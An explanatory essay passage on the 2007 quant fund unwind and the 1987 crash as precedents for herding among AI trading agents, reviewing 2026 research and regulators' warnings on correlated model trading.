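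The three portfolios of cheap stocks had been losing money since the start of July. The losses alone do not prove that funds were selling. According to Pedersen, cheap companies were also hurt because lenders had stopped financing takeovers, and buyers had been expected to bid for these companies. So Khandani and Lo also looked at trading volume. If funds were closing portfolios of this kind, the stocks at the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily, and from late July they did. The rankings explained more than 10 percent of the differences in trading volume between stocks in early August, but always less than 5 percent before July.

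The trade records suggest two bursts of selling. The first ran from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August. The second began when the market opened on Monday 6 August, lasted until about 1:00 p.m., and was heaviest in the shares of financial companies. The daily contrarian strategy gained 0.50 percent that Monday, so the first paper's method missed the start of the selling.

Losses became much worse on Wednesday, although for most of the five portfolios the unusual trading was no heavier on Wednesday and Thursday than earlier in the week. Khandani and Lo suspect that market makers had pulled back. By 2007 hedge funds did much of the market making that specialists had done in 1987, but they had no duty to keep trading. To estimate how such traders fared, Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy that bought the stocks with the worst returns over the previous five minutes and shorted those with the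 best. The strategy made steady profits in July but lost an average of 0.19 percent every five minutes on Wednesday 8 August. Contrarian positions chosen from Wednesday's price moves and held for the next five days, however, gained 8.2 percent, even without extra leverage.

Those figures could reflect either a shortage of traders willing to take the other side or a larger wave of selling. Khandani and Lo's direct estimate of price impact does not distinguish between the two. It had been rising since July, but it jumped most sharply on Friday 10 August, two days after market makers are thought to have left.

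### An unknown first seller

Nobody has publicly identified the fund or bank that sold first. In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but by 2008 they doubted that even those directly involved knew everything. They also think it possible that the selling began without any forced sale, when several managers independently decided to reduce their borrowing, unaware of how many others held the same stocks.

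Pedersen's account is closer to the industry, but he also says that the precise origin is hard to determine. In the sequence he thinks likely, banks and hedge funds with credit losses sold stocks in July to raise cash, and some banks closed their quant trading desks. Funds that invest in hedge funds also withdrew money. The large-scale selling then began on 6 August.

Cont and Wagalath tried to infer what was sold using only prices. In their model, a fund that sells many stocks at once makes those stocks move together more than usual. They compared price movements from 6 to 9 August with those in the year before 6 August, and estimated which portfolio's sale had caused the extra co-movement. That portfolio had long positions in 250 companies and short positions in 237, and was almost exactly market-neutral. The result supports the main claim of the unwind hypothesis using a different method,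 and the portfolio's neutrality explains why index funds avoided the losses.

The details of that portfolio are much less certain, because the estimate infers positions in 487 stocks from only four days of returns. Cont and Wagalath also report $15 of long positions and $14 of short positions per $1 of capital. They appear to define capital as the difference between the two, which is close to zero for any market-neutral fund, so the figure is not comparable with Khandani and Lo's 8 to 1. Their model explains why index funds were unharmed without assuming that market makers withdrew. But it holds the market's capacity to absorb orders fixed, so it cannot show whether they withdrew.

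The evidence is strongest for shared holdings. Two methods, one based on simulated strategies and the other on how stocks moved together, point to the sale of a large market-neutral portfolio that resembled many others. The evidence for shared leverage is good but less direct. At 2 to 1 leverage, the simulated strategy lost 6.85 percent in three days and recovered most of it on Friday. Many funds could have survived that without selling. At 8 to 1, the same price moves could easily have pushed a fund past its borrowing limit.

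There is much less evidence that the funds shared code. Many used the same risk software, which may have pushed them towards the same stocks, but none of these studies shows that they ran the same trading programs. The odd-and-even example shows that funds could lose money together without doing so. Two funds running identical code with little borrowed money might have kept their positions until Friday. A regulator who wanted to prevent a repeat would have learned more from the funds' positions and debts than from their software.

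### Hedge fund losses in 2026

Hedge funds of different kinds have again been losing money on the same days. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), an article on HedgeCo.Net, reports Goldman Sachs data on three groups: funds whose managers pick stocks by studying companies, quant funds, and funds that combine several strategies. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups never all lost more than 0.8 percent on the same day. In 2026 they did so on three days, 4 February, 28 July and 15 October.

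Crowding, where many investors hold the same positions, played a part in October. Hedge funds were selling shares in chipmakers, data centers and other companies tied to AI. According to Goldman's figures, they were mostly selling stocks they owned, with little new short selling. The pressure continued into November, and hedge funds as a whole lost more than 3 percent in the week to 20 November, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

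These episodes differ from August 2007 in two ways. First, human stock pickers lost about as much as computer-driven funds, which suggests the losses came from a popular investment theme more than from a common trading method. Second, stock markets were falling, and South Korea's main index dropped more than 7 percent on 15 October. In 2007 the losses began while the S&P 500 was rising, so a hidden unwind was the most likely explanation. In October 2026 a fund could have lost 1 percent in a day just because it owned stocks that many investors were selling.

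## How the two episodes are used as warnings about AI trading agents

The argument that connects 1987 and 2007 to AI trading agents has three premises:

1. The agents share models, data or risk rules.
2. They therefore trade alike.
3. The market cannot absorb their combined orders without a large change in price.

In October 1987, portfolio insurers sold far more than market makers could take on, which is good evidence that a market can fail to absorb orders from many similar sellers. The crash is less informative about how traders come to act alike, because the insurers had all adopted versions of one selling rule.

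The August 2007 losses are better evidence than the 1987 crash that AI agents chosen separately could trade alike. The quant funds had no common rule, but they worked from the same price histories and arrived at similar positions. AI agents could do the same if most of them depend on a few models trained on much the same data. Researchers would still have to test the agents themselves to find out whether they do, because the funds' behaviour in 2007 cannot establish it.

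The two cases also don't show how often shared strategies cause trouble, because people cite them for having gone wrong. Both strategies had come through earlier shocks. Portfolio insurers were already in business in September 1986, when stocks fell sharply in a day and no crash followed. The contrarian strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated made money on the day Russia defaulted in 1998. Less money followed each strategy then, so these outcomes don't prove that the strategies were safe, but any estimate of how often such strategies cause trouble would have to include them.

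### What officials have said

Officials have mostly warned in general terms about AI agents acting alike. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She did not mention 1987 or 2007. She also said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

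On 16 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned that traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He added that traders were not yet widely using generative AI for autonomous trading. In a Federal Reserve survey published a few days earlier, 87 percent of contacts had named AI as a risk to the financial system. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks, the financing of AI and a slowdown in AI earnings as worries from the survey, but not herding among trading models, which Barr added.

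Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that month that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). In October 2025 he had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons).

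Individual investors may be handing trading decisions to AI agents faster than trading firms are. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*).

Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that AI agents managing people's savings would combine the shared formula of 1987, the overlapping positions of 2007 and automatic selling when risk rises.

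### How similarly language models trade

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of whether AI agents trade alike. One of its five authors is Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the studies of August 2007 with Khandani, but the paper cites a different precedent, the Flash Crash of 2010, when American stocks briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value.

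Ross and colleagues gave seven large language models 64 descriptions of a market, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. For each model, they estimated how strongly its orders responded to the gap and subtracted that response from the orders. They then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

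Pairs of models that scored higher on two general benchmarks had more strongly correlated residuals. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. If that holds up, a regulator could not make agents trade differently from one another just by having firms buy from different suppliers.

The leftover part of an order is not necessarily a mistake, because two competent models will both buy if a favourable analyst report is a good reason to buy. The sample is also small. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could shift the result considerably.

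Correlation matters because it limits how far the models' differences cancel out. Write s for the variance of one model's leftover orders, a measure of how widely they fluctuate, r for the average correlation between models, and N for the number of models. The variance of their average is

(1 − r)s / N + rs

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second does not depend on N, so it sets a floor. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which puts r at about 0.48. With those values, the formula gives:

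| Number of models | Variance of the average | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| No limit | 0.010 | 0 |

Averaging ten models instead of one removes almost half of the variance, but increasing the number to a million removes very little more. However many models are added, their average still fluctuates about as much as the average of two independent ones.

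### When agreement improves prices

Traders who act alike do no harm if they all push the price towards what the asset is worth. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for a single asset, where AI agents traded alongside a market maker and "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The asset's fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents received an imperfect signal of it.

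The price stayed closer to fair value as AI agents replaced more of the noise traders, and this held for each of the three models tested. This result is a serious objection to any simple comparison with 1987. Portfolio insurers sold because the price had fallen, regardless of what the stocks were worth. Agents that judge value correctly would buy after such a fall, and buyers of that kind were scarce on 19 October.

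The benefit disappeared when the agents shared bad information. In another version, every agent received eight pieces of commentary in each round, all saying that the fair-value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high. When AI agents did all the trading except the market maker's, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42 percent of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, pushed the price in the right direction. When the pieces of commentary conflicted, the agents still priced the asset better than noise traders did.

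The misleading commentary was an extreme test because it was unanimous and constant and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. When AI agents had replaced all the noise traders, nobody was left to profit by betting against them. Real markets contain people who make a living that way, although in August 2007 they took several days to reverse the funds' losses.

The experiments also do not fully match the paper's title. Each simulated market contained agents based on only one model, so the simulation did not test whether the stronger correlation among more capable models makes a market less stable. Ross and colleagues infer that risk by combining the results of the two experiments.

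### Shared opinions and shared risk rules

Agents can also share the rules that limit their risk. In Kohli's simulation, AI agents manage savings in a market of 20 large American stocks, with price movements drawn from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, the agents hold 5 percent of the market. They form opinions about individual stocks and check their clients' risk every day. Half of them reduce their stock holdings when volatility rises above a target. Three in ten halve their holdings after a client has lost 15 percent, a rule similar to portfolio insurance but cruder.

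Shared opinions led to crowding in single stocks but little selling of the market as a whole, because an agent usually sells one stock to buy another it rates higher. Shared risk rules, however, made many agents sell everything at once. The crowding resembles August 2007, when quant funds lost heavily while the S&P 500 rose, and the mass selling resembles October 1987.

Kohli measured market-wide damage by the five-day falls that the agents' own trading caused. The tail loss, the fall that only 1 percent of five-day periods exceeded, was about 1.4 percent in the main version. At first, one company supplied the models for about 80 percent of agents, roughly its share of chatbot use in September 2026. Dividing the agents equally among ten suppliers raised tail losses by 0.2 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Tail losses fell by 63 percent when Kohli applied three other measures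 together, giving agents different risk thresholds, spreading their trades over five days and capping their total trading under stress.

Having more suppliers did help when only one supplier's model went wrong. Kohli gave one supplier's agents a mistaken, pessimistic view of the market for five days. Prices fell by about 1 percent when that supplier served 80 percent of agents, and by 0.2 percent when it served 10 percent. When every supplier's agents made the mistake, prices fell by more than 1 percent, regardless of the number of suppliers. Shared opinions can therefore cause market-wide selling if they are about the whole market.

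Kohli cites both 1987 and 2007 but replayed seven other episodes in the simulation, adding agents that held 10 percent of the market. The price data start too late for 1987, and the agents cannot sell short, so they could not have held the market-neutral portfolios that lost money in August 2007. The agents deepened the Covid crash of 2020, a fall of about 40 percent, by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they sold early and began buying back before the market reached its low, which raised the low slightly.

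This is the same feedback loop that portfolio insurance created, but it is weaker here because Kohli assumes that each additional dollar of selling moves the price less than the last. Within the range of adoption that Kohli considers realistic, the selling never becomes self-sustaining. Kohli's assumption about price impact could be too optimistic if market makers withdrew as sales mounted, as some did in 1987.

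The agents in this simulation also follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli takes the correlation between their opinions from Ross and colleagues' experiment, so the simulation does not independently measure how similarly AI models trade. It shows what would happen if many AI agents had risk rules like these. Nobody yet has data on how real agents trade at that scale.

### Letting the model decide when to sell

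Wang and Saxena asked three language models how they would trade in a range of market conditions, and programmed simulated agents to follow the answers. They then started a crash from outside, with no attacker involved, through a large program of sales. The stock fell 9.2 percent before it recovered.

The drop grew to 17.3 percent when 400 agents followed a DeepSeek model, which tended to sell as the price fell. It was 10.8 percent when 400 agents followed a Google model. Agents following an OpenAI model, which did not trade on price changes alone, had no effect. Agents can therefore share one model without making a crash worse, if that model doesn't sell as the price falls.

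When Wang and Saxena divided the agents among the three models, the drop was 12.8 percent, well below the drop with DeepSeek alone. This seems to contradict Kohli, who found no benefit from a wider choice of suppliers, but the selling has different triggers in the two studies. Kohli's agents sell because of risk rules that stay the same whichever model generates their opinions. In Wang and Saxena's market, the model determines when an agent sells, so fewer agents sell together when the models are mixed.

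A hard loss limit outside the model removed the agents' effect altogether. Once an agent had lost 3 percent of a full position, the limit stopped it from trading but did not sell its shares, and the price fall returned to 9.2 percent. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss, an order to sell at the same threshold, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The first agents' sales pushed others past their thresholds, and those agents sold too, so adding a stop-loss to make each agent safer would recreate the feedback loop of 1987.

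The exact numbers depend on the setup. The simulated stock was thinly traded, and the agents made their decisions on a common four-minute cycle. 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the crash to 17.3 percent on this cycle and to 13.3 percent when their cycles differed in length. Real agents would not all share a clock, though important news could make many of them act at once.

### Agents that anticipate one another

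A portfolio insurer's formula took no account of what other insurers were doing, but an AI agent could consider how other traders were behaving. If the agent recognised that automatic sales were causing a price to fall, it might buy and so limit the fall, as investors do in Gennotte and Leland's model when they know the insurers' plans.

The same insight could also lead an agent to join the selling and buy back later, as some traders did in October 1987 and as the second trader does in Pedersen's model. Even an agent that reasons better about other traders may not buy, because its decision depends on whether it expects enough buyers to appear before it runs out of money or reaches a loss limit. Kohli acknowledges that traders who anticipate the agents' orders could dampen the selling or trade ahead of it, but the simulation includes no such traders.

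In a related European Central Bank study from May 2026, Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik, Agnese Leonello and Ettore Panetti simulated agents that could keep their shares in a fund or redeem them. Both language models and simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error amplified distress, according to Central Banking's *AI architecture ‘a source of financial instability’*. The Bank of England is also running experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden said these should help identify which features of an agent's design lead to herding.
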